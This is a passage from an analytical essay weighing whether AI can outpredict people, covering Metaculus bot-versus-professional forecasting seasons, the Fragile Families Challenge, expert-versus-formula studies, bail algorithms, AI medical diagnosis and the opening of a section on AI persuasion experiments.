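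The professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots had only the last hour and a half. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It chose the ten members of the bot team by ranking the bots on questions the professionals did not answer. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

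Metaculus scores the teams by the probability that each gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it *b* and the professionals *p*, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(*b*/*p*).

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. At an average of −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about a 41% chance when the professionals gave it 50%. The table converts each season's average in this way. Wilson (2026) published the spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, in September and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

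| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' probability where professionals gave 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 44.7% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 45.7% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 41.9% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 49.9% |

The last interval is calculated from the reported p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is weaker evidence of a tie even though it is closer to zero. The professionals have finished ahead in all six seasons, but chance could easily explain their last two leads.

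The bots made no visible progress during the first four seasons. Metaculus notes that their true level could have been about −15 throughout. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they closed nearly the whole gap. Newer language models probably account for part of this, since all ten of the top developers who answered a survey had used GPT-5.2 or a later model. The programs around the models also improved. In mid-2025, a simple bot with one fixed prompt came second out of 96, but in spring 2026 the best bot of that kind came 18th out of 173.

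The two teams also agreed more on individual questions. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the difference between them on a question fell from about 42 points in mid-2025 to about 18 in spring 2026. This could be because both teams were approaching the best possible use of the same public information, as step 2 implies. It could also be because both relied on the same news reports and perhaps the same AI tools, in which case they could share blind spots. The agreement may have weakened in the summer season. If that season had about as many questions as the spring one, its p-value implies a standard deviation of about 32 points.

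Individual professionals did better against the bots than the team scores suggest. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer, according to Wilson, four did. Bots gain more than professionals from being combined, but only if the bots are good. In summer, a team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

The spring bots were ahead on numerical questions (+3.5) and behind on yes-or-no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0). These samples are too small to establish much, but most political questions are yes-or-no. The website also rejects extremely bad numerical forecasts, which protects the bots from their worst mistakes on the type of question where they did best.

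Metaculus mentions no rule against the professionals using AI tools. Many top forecasters already use AI to find information, according to Telling the Future, a newsletter by the forecaster Robert de Neufville. The contest may therefore be between AI and humans aided by AI. However, a professional who asks a language model to research a question has more help than the simple tools in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would provide.

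### The Metaculus Cup and the luck of fifty questions

Hundreds of people and bots enter the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, each season. Entrants get more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. A bot won it on 5 September. Bots also took second and fifth place, and people took third and fourth, the Hindustan Times reported.

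The winning developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a few thousand dollars on his bot. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Preseen dropped out of the top five. These reversals could mean that a hobbyist found something the companies missed, but we would also expect them if luck decides the order among entrants of similar skill.

The Cup has only about fifty questions, which would be too few to show reliably which side was better in the spring contest between professionals and bots. Suppose the professionals' true advantage is 1.25 points per question, with a standard deviation of 18. Over 50 questions, the standard error of the average would be 18/√50, or about 2.5 points, which is twice the advantage. The bots would then finish ahead about 31% of the time. It would take about 840 questions for the advantage to reach two standard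 errors.

Individuals are even harder to rank than teams. The best professional in spring averaged 25.3 points, and the ninth best averaged 20.6. The 95% interval for the leader's average was about 6 points either way over 99 questions, and would be about 9 points either way over 50. Either margin is larger than the 4.7-point gap between first and ninth. Questions about related events, such as a war and the price of oil, make ranking harder still, because someone who is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the other.

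Two weeks before the summer Cup ended, AI systems held five of the top ten places. If those ten entrants had been equally good and luck had decided their final order, AI would have had a 22% chance of taking both first and second place (5/10 × 4/9). De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls such results exhibitions rather than stringent head-to-head tests, which seems right. The Cup shows that bots now belong among the leaders, which few forecasters believed a year earlier, but it cannot show that they are better than the best people.

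The Cup's scoring may also favor machines for a reason other than judgment. A bot can check the news every hour for four months, which a person with a job can't do. Constant monitoring matters less in the contest between professionals and bots, which takes each forecast at a single moment, and professionals still have a slight lead there.

### Whether people have left room above them

If people and AI are now level, the dispute depends on whether AI scores keep rising. Earlier research on human forecasters gives one reason to think they could, even if they seem to have reached a limit. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters were therefore well short of the limit,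 though someone who had tested only them might have concluded that the world was too unpredictable for that accuracy at 300 days. The study doesn't show how far superforecasters are from the limit.

The best evidence that there is little room to improve on simple forecasting models is still the 2010 study by Goel, Reeves and colleagues, in which markets beat such models by only 3% for sports and 6% for films. Those figures are based on root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error. Alexander objects in Astral Codex Ten that this measure makes large differences in skill look small. In the football data, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was playing at home improved it by 0.8 points. The market, where people traded on everything they knew, improved on that second model by another 0.4 points, half as much as the records had added.

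The earlier example of events with a 0.7 chance shows why the percentages are so low. Going from total ignorance to the best possible forecast lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. That reduces its square root by only 8%, from 0.5 to about 0.458, so a 4% gain would be about half of the possible improvement.

Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated Alexander's other objection, about evenly matched teams, and repeated the analysis on games between a team with a winning record and a team with a losing one. The model based only on which team was at home got worse, with an error of 15.1, but the model with win-loss records had an error of 13.5 and the best market 13.0. Even in these games, the market improved on the win-loss model by less than 4%. This answers the objection well for football, but Alexander doubts that it carries over to geopolitics, where forecasters have already improved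 on a 50% guess by much more.

The films are a better case for Alexander. The simple model there used the number of screens a film was opening on and how often people had searched for it on Google. Those two numbers are enough to tell a Disney blockbuster from an independent film on three screens, which leaves little for judgment to add. Many political questions, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty, have no comparable number that a forecaster can look up.

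The study therefore supports step 1 better than step 2. In some domains, a crowd of traders and a simple formula both leave a great deal of error, but a near tie between them doesn't show whether a more capable forecaster would do better.

Alexander's 70% estimate for AI going far beyond the best people rests partly on his three possible ceilings of 56, 65 and 85. Each supposes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before:

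- For 56, the advance is from the simple models to the markets in the 2010 study.
- For 65, it is from professional superforecasters to Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters with good tools. He puts the team at 50 and the professionals at 35, a lead of 15 points, and another 15 gives 65.
- For 85, it is from chess grandmasters to engines. In 1997 the best person could still have beaten the machine with a one-pawn head start. Now 2.4 pawns might be needed, which he rounds up to three. A three-pawn head start is worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds roughly three times Samotsvety's lead.

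The second and third estimates of the ceiling depend heavily on Samotsvety's score, which comes from the team's own account of its record. A reviewer told Alexander that a score of 40 would be more realistic than 50. That would reduce the lead from 15 points to 5 and the second estimate from 65 to 45. The chess estimate would drop even more, because it multiplies the same lead by three.

A more basic problem is that all three methods assume at least one more advance of a familiar size. They could not have shown that people are already at the limit, so they are not evidence against step 2. They do show what different amounts of room for improvement would mean in practice. Alexander's better reasons for 70% are the contrast between sports and geopolitics and the fact that some questions seem to involve little chance. For example, he suspects that someone who fully understood AI and economics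 could say with some confidence whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050.

De Neufville thinks the bots still have much room to improve, because some of their flaws look easy to fix. They are sometimes overconfident, and they sometimes cannot open web pages that people can read easily. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind partly because he now thinks hard-to-explain judgment matters less than he did then. He argues that people use it when a proper analysis would take too long. A bot can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

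Results from Metaculus bear on Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasting takes little computation. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering. The bot that reasoned more won in all eight pairs. This would happen by chance once in 256 tries if the pairs were independent, but they were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. With GPT-5.1, more reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3. More reasoning about similar evidence can therefore improve a forecast considerably, at least for bots that are weaker than the best people.

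Other figures from the same comparison suggest slower progress. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 8.5. GPT-5.2, released eight months later, scored 8.6 with high reasoning effort and the same prompt and news service. The intervals extend about 3 points on either side of each score, so GPT-5.2 could be somewhat better, but Alexander's trend line shows AI systems gaining 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, or about 7 points in eight months. If newer models improve mainly with the help of better research programs, the bots may be running out of easy gains from the models themselves, though one pair of models is too little evidence to say so with any confidence.

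According to the Hindustan Times, developers can also have a bot practice on a past event by giving it only the news from before the event, letting it forecast, then changing its instructions and repeating the process as often as they like. People can't practice this way because they can't forget an outcome they already know, such as who won an election. This partly makes up for the lack of a simulator like the ones that helped machines so much in games, although it works only if the model didn't already learn the outcome during training. Because there is only one history to test on, a developer who tries thousands of changes may also end up with a bot that suits the last few years but not the next one.

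### Longer, conditional and causal questions

Most of these results concern events that resolve within a few months. Companies and governments often need forecasts for years ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter least. A forecaster at the start-up Mantic told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people still have an advantage at that range, but nobody has been able to test this rigorously, because good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Astral Codex Ten identifies just one study of forecasts over 25 years, and it covers only people.

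Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would fall by half by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. This agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. All three may have reasoned well or made the same error, and nobody will know which for more than a decade. But FutureSearch's answer took five minutes and cost $8, while a forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

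A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. Conditional questions matter more for decisions than plain forecasts do. About a year before Alexander spoke to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026, they had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. They were preparing a new benchmark to measure this.

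Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what an action would cause. For example, if a bad economy leads voters to elect Democrats and the economy then stays bad, Democratic wins will be correlated with a bad economy even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it. One remedy is to make a separate forecast for each combination of relevant circumstances, including whether the economy was good or bad before the vote, and compare cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A team of people could hardly forecast them all, but an AI system could do it at a somewhat higher cost.

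Those forecasts are hard to check because only one of the combinations happens, so the institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a computer game about building a civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing, and play on many times to see the range of results. If AI systems do much worse on causal questions than on ordinary ones inside the game, the same may be true outside it. But a system that answers causal questions well about the game may not do so about an economy.

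Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated progress. Forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works poorly if the process is speeding up. These misses are strongly correlated, so they may amount to one large mistake rather than many. Because people and AI systems both underestimated progress, a tie between them in a tournament would not have revealed the error.

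Tournaments also don't test how well forecasters choose questions. Alexander argues that a much better forecaster would notice dangers that nobody had thought to ask about, such as a pandemic before anyone had heard of the virus. According to The Straits Times article *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Mantic says the most advanced systems can now write their own questions about the future and assign probabilities to the answers. If AI systems are better than people at choosing questions, scores on a fixed list of questions will understate their advantage.

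### Results that would settle the prediction

Parity in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts. AI scores should level off near those of the best human teams if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and rise past them if Alexander is right. The bet on unaided people that ran to the end of November 2026 is also hard to judge. The best bot finished ahead of six of the ten professionals in the summer contest, but the professionals may have used AI, and as a team they did as well as the bots.

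Alexander's ceilings are one way to quantify "meaningfully." In his example of a market at 50%, they correspond to forecasts of 54%, 56% and 62%. On Metaculus's scale for comparing two teams, those would be leads of about 8, 11 and 22 points. The upper ends of the spring and summer intervals are about 2 and 6 points, so the best bots had not reached even the lowest ceiling by the end of 2026.

An AI lead of 8 points or more over several seasons would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, provided the contest matched their wording. The questions would have to be geopolitical, and the human side would have to be a team that could discuss them and use simple tools. Narayanan and Kapoor were unsure how much to allow for poor calibration, so the organizers could also correct the team's probabilities with a formula based on its past record. If the AI system still led by 8 points,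 calibration would not explain the lead. Some developers give their systems paywalled data, so the team would need the same data for the contest to be a fair comparison of skill.

No single result could confirm the prediction, because a better system might always arrive next year. It would become much more credible if AI systems improved greatly at other work for several years while their forecasting lead over people stayed within a point or two. But the lead could also stay small because the professionals were consulting the same systems. Organizers could check for this by keeping a second human team that uses only 2025 tools. They could also enter old AI systems alongside new ones. If the new systems kept beating the old ones by the same margin, they would not be near a limit, whatever their score against people.

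The contests already scheduled are too small to measure a narrow lead reliably. The fall Cup, which Metaculus (2026) opened on 28 August, runs until 1 January 2027 and will have the same trouble ranking close rivals as the summer Cup. The contest announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* is open to AI systems and allows questions that take until the end of 2027 to resolve, but it will have only about 35 questions. A season of 100 questions between professionals and bots would probably reveal a true lead of 8 points. Detecting a lead of 2 points would take more than 300 questions even with the small spread of spring 2026, and about 1,000 with the spread implied by the summer result.

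## Predicting individual lives and diagnosing patients

A forecasting tournament may take a season to produce fifty resolved questions. Long-running surveys, court files and hospital records contain thousands of cases with known outcomes, so researchers can use them to compare prediction methods much more precisely. In courts and hospitals, researchers can also compare machines with people who make such predictions for a living.

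### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how American families would be doing when their child was 15. The contest used a long-running study of children born in large US cities around 2000. Participants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's birth to age nine. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest. In all, 160 teams submitted valid entries. Narayanan was a co-author, so his later views on irreducible error draw on experience with this kind of data.

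The contest measured accuracy by

*R*² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (mean squared error of always predicting the average).

An *R*² of 0 means the predictions are no better than predicting the average for every family, and 1 means they are perfect. Salganik and colleagues report that the best entries reached 0.23 for material hardship, such as going hungry or falling behind on bills, and 0.19 for the child's school grades. For the other four outcomes (the child's perseverance, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training), the best values were between 0.03 and 0.06. Even an *R*² of 0.19 reduces the typical error by only 10%, because √(1 − 0.19) = 0.9.

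These values are hard to compare across outcomes, partly because some events are much rarer than others. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, 21% of the families in the training data had a layoff but only 6% had an eviction. Giving every family a 6% chance of eviction already produces a Brier score of about 0.056, and forecasts with an *R*² of 0.05 lower it only to about 0.054. Those forecasts hardly help to identify the families who will be evicted, even though their score looks excellent.

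The best entries were also only slightly better than a regression with four variables. A sociologist had chosen the variables, which were the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age nine. This regression beat many of the 160 teams. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, and they mostly failed on the same children, especially those with unusually high or low grades.

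The contest results resemble the situation in the four-step argument, because much of the outcome looks unpredictable and much more sophisticated formulas gained almost nothing. But the contest didn't test human judgment, since it compared simple formulas with complex ones and no teacher or social worker made predictions. The near tie among 160 teams also doesn't prove that they reached the floor on prediction error, because they all learned from the same small set of families.

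### Why the predictions failed

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split squared error as the earlier Brier score formula does. The irreducible part is the variation in outcomes among children with identical recorded histories. The rest, which they call learning error, comes from the gap between the prediction for those children and their true average outcome.

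Learning error could have been large in the Fragile Families Challenge, because the teams had nearly 13,000 variables but only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if an expert had narrowed the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only pairs of them to interact, the model would still have had 500,500 numbers to estimate. Better background knowledge about children might therefore have improved the predictions without any new survey questions, though Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has such knowledge.

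To study the irreducible part, their team interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), were far from what the contest's best model had predicted. The interviewer did not know the child's grades or the prediction.

The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for one boy, Charles, but he reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother banned the basement. Another child, Bella, began to struggle after her father died unexpectedly. Charles's term in the basement and the death of Bella's father both came after the survey at age nine, so no analysis of the survey could have used them.

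Other surprises came from facts that somebody could have known in time. Lola got 3.75, much better than the predicted 3.04. The survey had not recorded that an elderly neighbor got her ready for school every morning when she was small, or that her grandparents later took in her and her mother. Hennessey got 1.25 when the model predicted 2.71. At nine she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available, but the interview showed that the relationship was far worse than that answer suggests.

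A relative who knew Lola or Hennessey had information that the model lacked, so her error floor was lower. However, it is easy to find a convincing cause after learning the result. Many children lose a parent without their grades falling, and knowing about a neighbor's help would improve predictions only if such help mattered for many children. Lundberg and colleagues found no short list of missing questions that they think would have greatly improved the predictions.

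### Hundreds of outcomes and three years of births

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) checked whether the six outcomes in the contest were unusually hard to predict. They used the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, and trained up to 15,160 models for each. The median *R*² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

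Cantrell and colleagues then compared their models with a regression that used only the single most closely related variable. The median gain in *R*² was 0.01. Among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the median *R*² was 0.35, but the gain was only 0.06.

The teenager's height seemed to be an exception, since the complex model, which used thousands of variables, scored 0.62, while a formula using only the child's sex scored 0.33. Adding one obvious predictor, the child's height percentile at age nine, raised the simple formula's score to 0.62 as well.

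These results are preliminary, because the preprint uses only half of the families and the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. They also tested standard methods rather than the newest ones, which may make better use of small datasets or of other kinds of data. The older methods could not have learned much from an essay, for example, but *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by people born in Britain in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did.

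A Dutch contest provides a rare estimate of the floor. In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some used a survey with known outcomes for 1,382 people. Others used government registers covering about six million people, with records of income, schooling, housing and family going back to 1995.

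The contest scored entries by F1, which combines two percentages. Precision is the share of the people a model picks who do have a child, and recall is the share of new parents whom it picks. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The best survey model had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. The best register model scored 0.59. A large language model and another neural network trained on life histories both scored 0.57 on the registers, slightly below an older method based on decision trees.

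The two scores are not directly comparable, because more of the people in the survey had children. But the survey model also had the smaller squared error when both models predicted the same people. Its main advantage was that the survey asked people whether and when they wanted a child. A formula that used only this answer scored 0.64, which beat most of the survey entries. The answer was more useful for prediction than 25 years of official records on millions of people. Adding more people to the register data brought only marginal gains beyond about 100,000.

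To estimate how well births could be predicted at best, Sivak and colleagues simulated people whose age, partnership and wishes were fully known. Some couples conceived in the first month and others in the third year, some pregnancies ended in miscarriage, and some contraception failed. Even with everything else known, the best possible F1 on the survey was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on how many births result from failed contraception.

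The best survey model was therefore at least 0.10 below the estimated ceiling. Better prediction probably couldn't close all of this gap, because the simulated people never separate or change their minds about having children, as real people do. But medical or genetic data might predict some of the outcomes that are random in the simulation. The estimate supports step 1, since chance in conception and pregnancy is enough to prevent perfect prediction, but it gives no reason to think that today's predictors are already at the limit.

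### Experts against formulas

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert who weighs the facts of a case in her head predicts better than a formula that combines them. He reviewed about twenty studies of outcomes such as success in training and recovery from mental illness, and found that the formula nearly always did as well or better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly more accurate in 33 to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while the experts were clearly more accurate in 6 to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. The experts did worse relative to the formulas when they had interviewed the person, although an interview should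 have given them more information.

Most of these formulas were very simple by today's standards. If a weighted sum of a few numbers beats a trained professional who has the same numbers, the professional's error was not as low as it could have been. But the many ties show that the gap was often small, and a formula can only use the information someone has put into it. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict he will go again this week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg would disagree.

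In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) seemed to reverse the usual result. They recruited people online, without requiring expertise in criminal justice, and showed them short descriptions of defendants in Florida, including age, sex and criminal record. Participants guessed whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial program that many American courts used, was right 65% of the time. A formula with two variables, age and number of previous convictions, also reached 67%.

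However, the typical individual was right only about 63% of the time. The crowd and the two-variable formula may both have been close to the lowest possible error rate for so little information, but the typical individual's error rate was somewhat higher. Voting helped because it cancelled some of the individuals' mistakes.

Lin and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But Dressel and Farid had told participants after every answer whether they were right, which courts cannot do. The algorithms did better than people when Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, and also when both people and algorithms received more information about each defendant, as they would in a real court.

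The difference was largest for violent crime, for which police rearrested only about 11% of the defendants. Without feedback, participants were right about 60% of the time and COMPAS about 89%. Someone who always answered "no" would also have been right about 89% of the time, so COMPAS's figure shows little skill. Participants did worse mainly because they expected far too many violent crimes, so poor calibration accounts for much of the gap.

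### Bail decisions

The best evidence on professionals comes from bail hearings, where an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm on past New York City cases and compared it with the judges who had decided them.

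The comparison is difficult because, when the algorithm would have released a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody knows how that defendant would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases almost at random and some judges are stricter than others.

Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm starts with the 90 whom the lenient judges released and jails the ten it rates most dangerous. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can count the offenses among the remaining 80 and compare them with the offenses among the 80 whom the strict judges released. Both sets of judges started with similar defendants and the release rates are now equal, so the difference in offenses shows whether the algorithm or the strict judges chose better.

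In a simulation of a full policy, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. The main measure of "crime" was failing to appear in court. These figures also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved roughly like released defendants with similar records. Judges may also care about things the algorithm did not predict, but the reductions included violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve them while reducing racial disparities.

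This is strong evidence against step 2 in the case of bail. The judges were experienced and had seen the defendants in person, but an algorithm that had only their files did considerably better. The gap was large even though reoffending involves a great deal of chance, as the 67% ceiling in the online experiment suggests.

### Noise in the world and noise in the judge

One explanation is that the judges added noise of their own. Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions, and in the 2017 version of the paper they concluded from it that judges seem to respond to noise as if it were signal.

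The Brier score shows what such inconsistency costs. Suppose an event has a true chance *p*, and a judge's estimate is *q* on average but varies from day to day with a variance of σ². If the variation is unrelated to the case, her expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)² + σ².

The first two terms are the same as in the earlier formula, and the third comes only from her inconsistency. In the earlier example, every event has a 0.7 chance and the best possible forecast beats total ignorance by 0.04. If her estimates average exactly 0.7 but typically vary by 0.15, inconsistency reduces that advantage by 0.15², or 0.0225, which is more than half of it, even though she has no bias.

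Inconsistency, unlike chance in the world, is easy to reduce. The average of four independent judgments has a quarter of the variance, which would lower the loss from inconsistency to about 0.006. A formula has no such variance because it always gives the same answer to the same facts. Even a formula that imitates an expert can be more accurate than the expert. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple models of how 29 clinicians used test results to distinguish psychotic patients from neurotic ones, and most of the models outperformed the clinicians they imitated.

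Differences between judges also cause errors. If one judge consistently puts a defendant's risk at 20% and her colleague consistently puts it at 50%, at least one of them is off by 15 percentage points or more. The decision then depends partly on which judge the defendant gets.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured how much bail judges differ in skill in a large American city where they can override an algorithm's recommendations. For 90% of the judges, defendants committed more misconduct before trial than they would have if the judge had followed the algorithm at the same release rate. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

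The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were no more experienced than their colleagues, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing that another defendant had committed a serious violent crime while on release.

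Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to imitate each group of judges using the facts in the files. The weaker judges predicted less accurately than the model that imitated them, which suggests that the other information they used was mostly noise. The stronger judges outperformed their model, so they had learned something useful in the courtroom. Some people can therefore outperform an algorithm in a noisy domain if they have information that it lacks, but most of these judges also had extra information and made worse predictions by using it.

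### Diagnosing patients

Diagnosis differs from predicting a child's grades because the answer usually exists already. The patient either has the infection or doesn't, and a culture, a scan or an autopsy may later show which. Much of the uncertainty comes from missing tests, and a new test can lower the Bayes error rate at once. Doctors are also inconsistent. In one study, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and their two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61.

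Diagnosis also benefits from knowledge that no single doctor can have, since there are thousands of diseases and most doctors never see the rare ones. A system that has read most of the medical literature has a large advantage even when it knows no more about the patient than the doctor does.

In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written cases. The doctors who had their usual references but no AI got a median score of 74% for their reasoning. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher. That model is now several generations old, so the result is better evidence that doctors' reasoning can be improved on than of what AI can do today.

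*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff and colleagues at Google, 2025) compared an AI system with doctors on 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI system included the right diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 59% of the cases, compared with 34% for doctors who had no help and 44% for doctors who could use search engines and standard medical references. Doctors ordinarily have these tools, which closed more than a third of the gap, so comparing the AI with unaided doctors overstates its lead.

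Microsoft's widely reported study had this problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori et al., 2025) turned 304 cases from the same journal into an exercise in which the doctor or machine starts with a few sentences about the patient and must ask for everything else, with a price on every test. Microsoft's system, built on OpenAI's o3 model, diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly and spent about $2,400 per patient on tests. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20% and spent about $2,960.

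The doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues, and all of them were generalists. In practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. But the exercise, unlike a fixed case description, measures how well a diagnostician chooses questions. A skilled one asks the questions that reveal the most, and the extra information lowers the minimum error rate she can reach. The machine gained a lead in this way while spending less than the doctors.

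The journal's cases are a poor sample of medicine because editors choose them for being hard and instructive, and each has a definite answer. Suppose a system flags a certain rare disease in 90% of the patients who have it and 5% of those who don't. If half the patients in a collection have the disease, 95% of the flags are correct. If only one patient in 1,000 has it, as in an ordinary clinic, fewer than 2% are correct, and the rest lead to needless tests. A high score on hard cases doesn't show that a system can recognize when a common symptom, such as a headache, has no serious cause.

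Brodeur and colleagues avoided some of this selection in a study of nearly 80 real patients from a Boston emergency department. They gave the records to OpenAI's o1 model and to two senior doctors, and other doctors graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Using only the information available at triage, the model gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for about two thirds of the patients, while the doctors did so for roughly half. The gap narrowed as test results and notes came in.

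That pattern suggests the model's advantage is greatest when there is little information, where, according to the argument from noise, everyone should be equally limited. But the sample is small, and the model and the doctors worked only from text. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is pale or in pain, but the model has that information only if someone writes it down. The doctors also gave second opinions on paper, which is not how they normally work. The study shows that it is possible to do better than two good doctors reading a file. The gap between a model and a full medical team, with its scans, specialists and time to watch the patient, is probably smaller.

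## Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion, unlike diagnosis, succeeds only if the listener changes their mind or acts, so the listener partly limits how persuasive any speaker can be. Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. By late 2026, AI systems had beaten trained people at changing political opinions and raising small donations, but researchers had barely tested requests that would seriously hurt the listener.

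### What limits a speaker

Someone who already rates her agreement with a policy at 90 out of 100 can move only 10 points further, and someone with a firm opposing view may not move at all. A person who would lose her savings by agreeing has good reason to refuse, however well the speaker argues. No argument works on anyone who has stopped paying attention. If these limits leave little room for persuasion, a brilliant speaker will do hardly better than a competent one. Nobody can calculate the limits, so researchers have to test whether better speakers still get better results.

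Most experiments randomly assign people to a control group or to a treatment group that receives a persuasive message or has a persuasive conversation. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings afterward. If the treatment group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8 percentage points. That could mean everyone moved by 8 points or one person in five moved by 40. Because people can say they agree without giving anything up, some experiments also give participants real money and ask them to part with it. Some contact participants again months later to see how much of the effect remains.

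### Model size and single messages

The first good evidence for a ceiling came from short written messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested 720 messages by 24 language models on 25,982 American adults. A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A model ten times larger therefore gained about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10), and gaining another 2.9 points required another tenfold increase in size.

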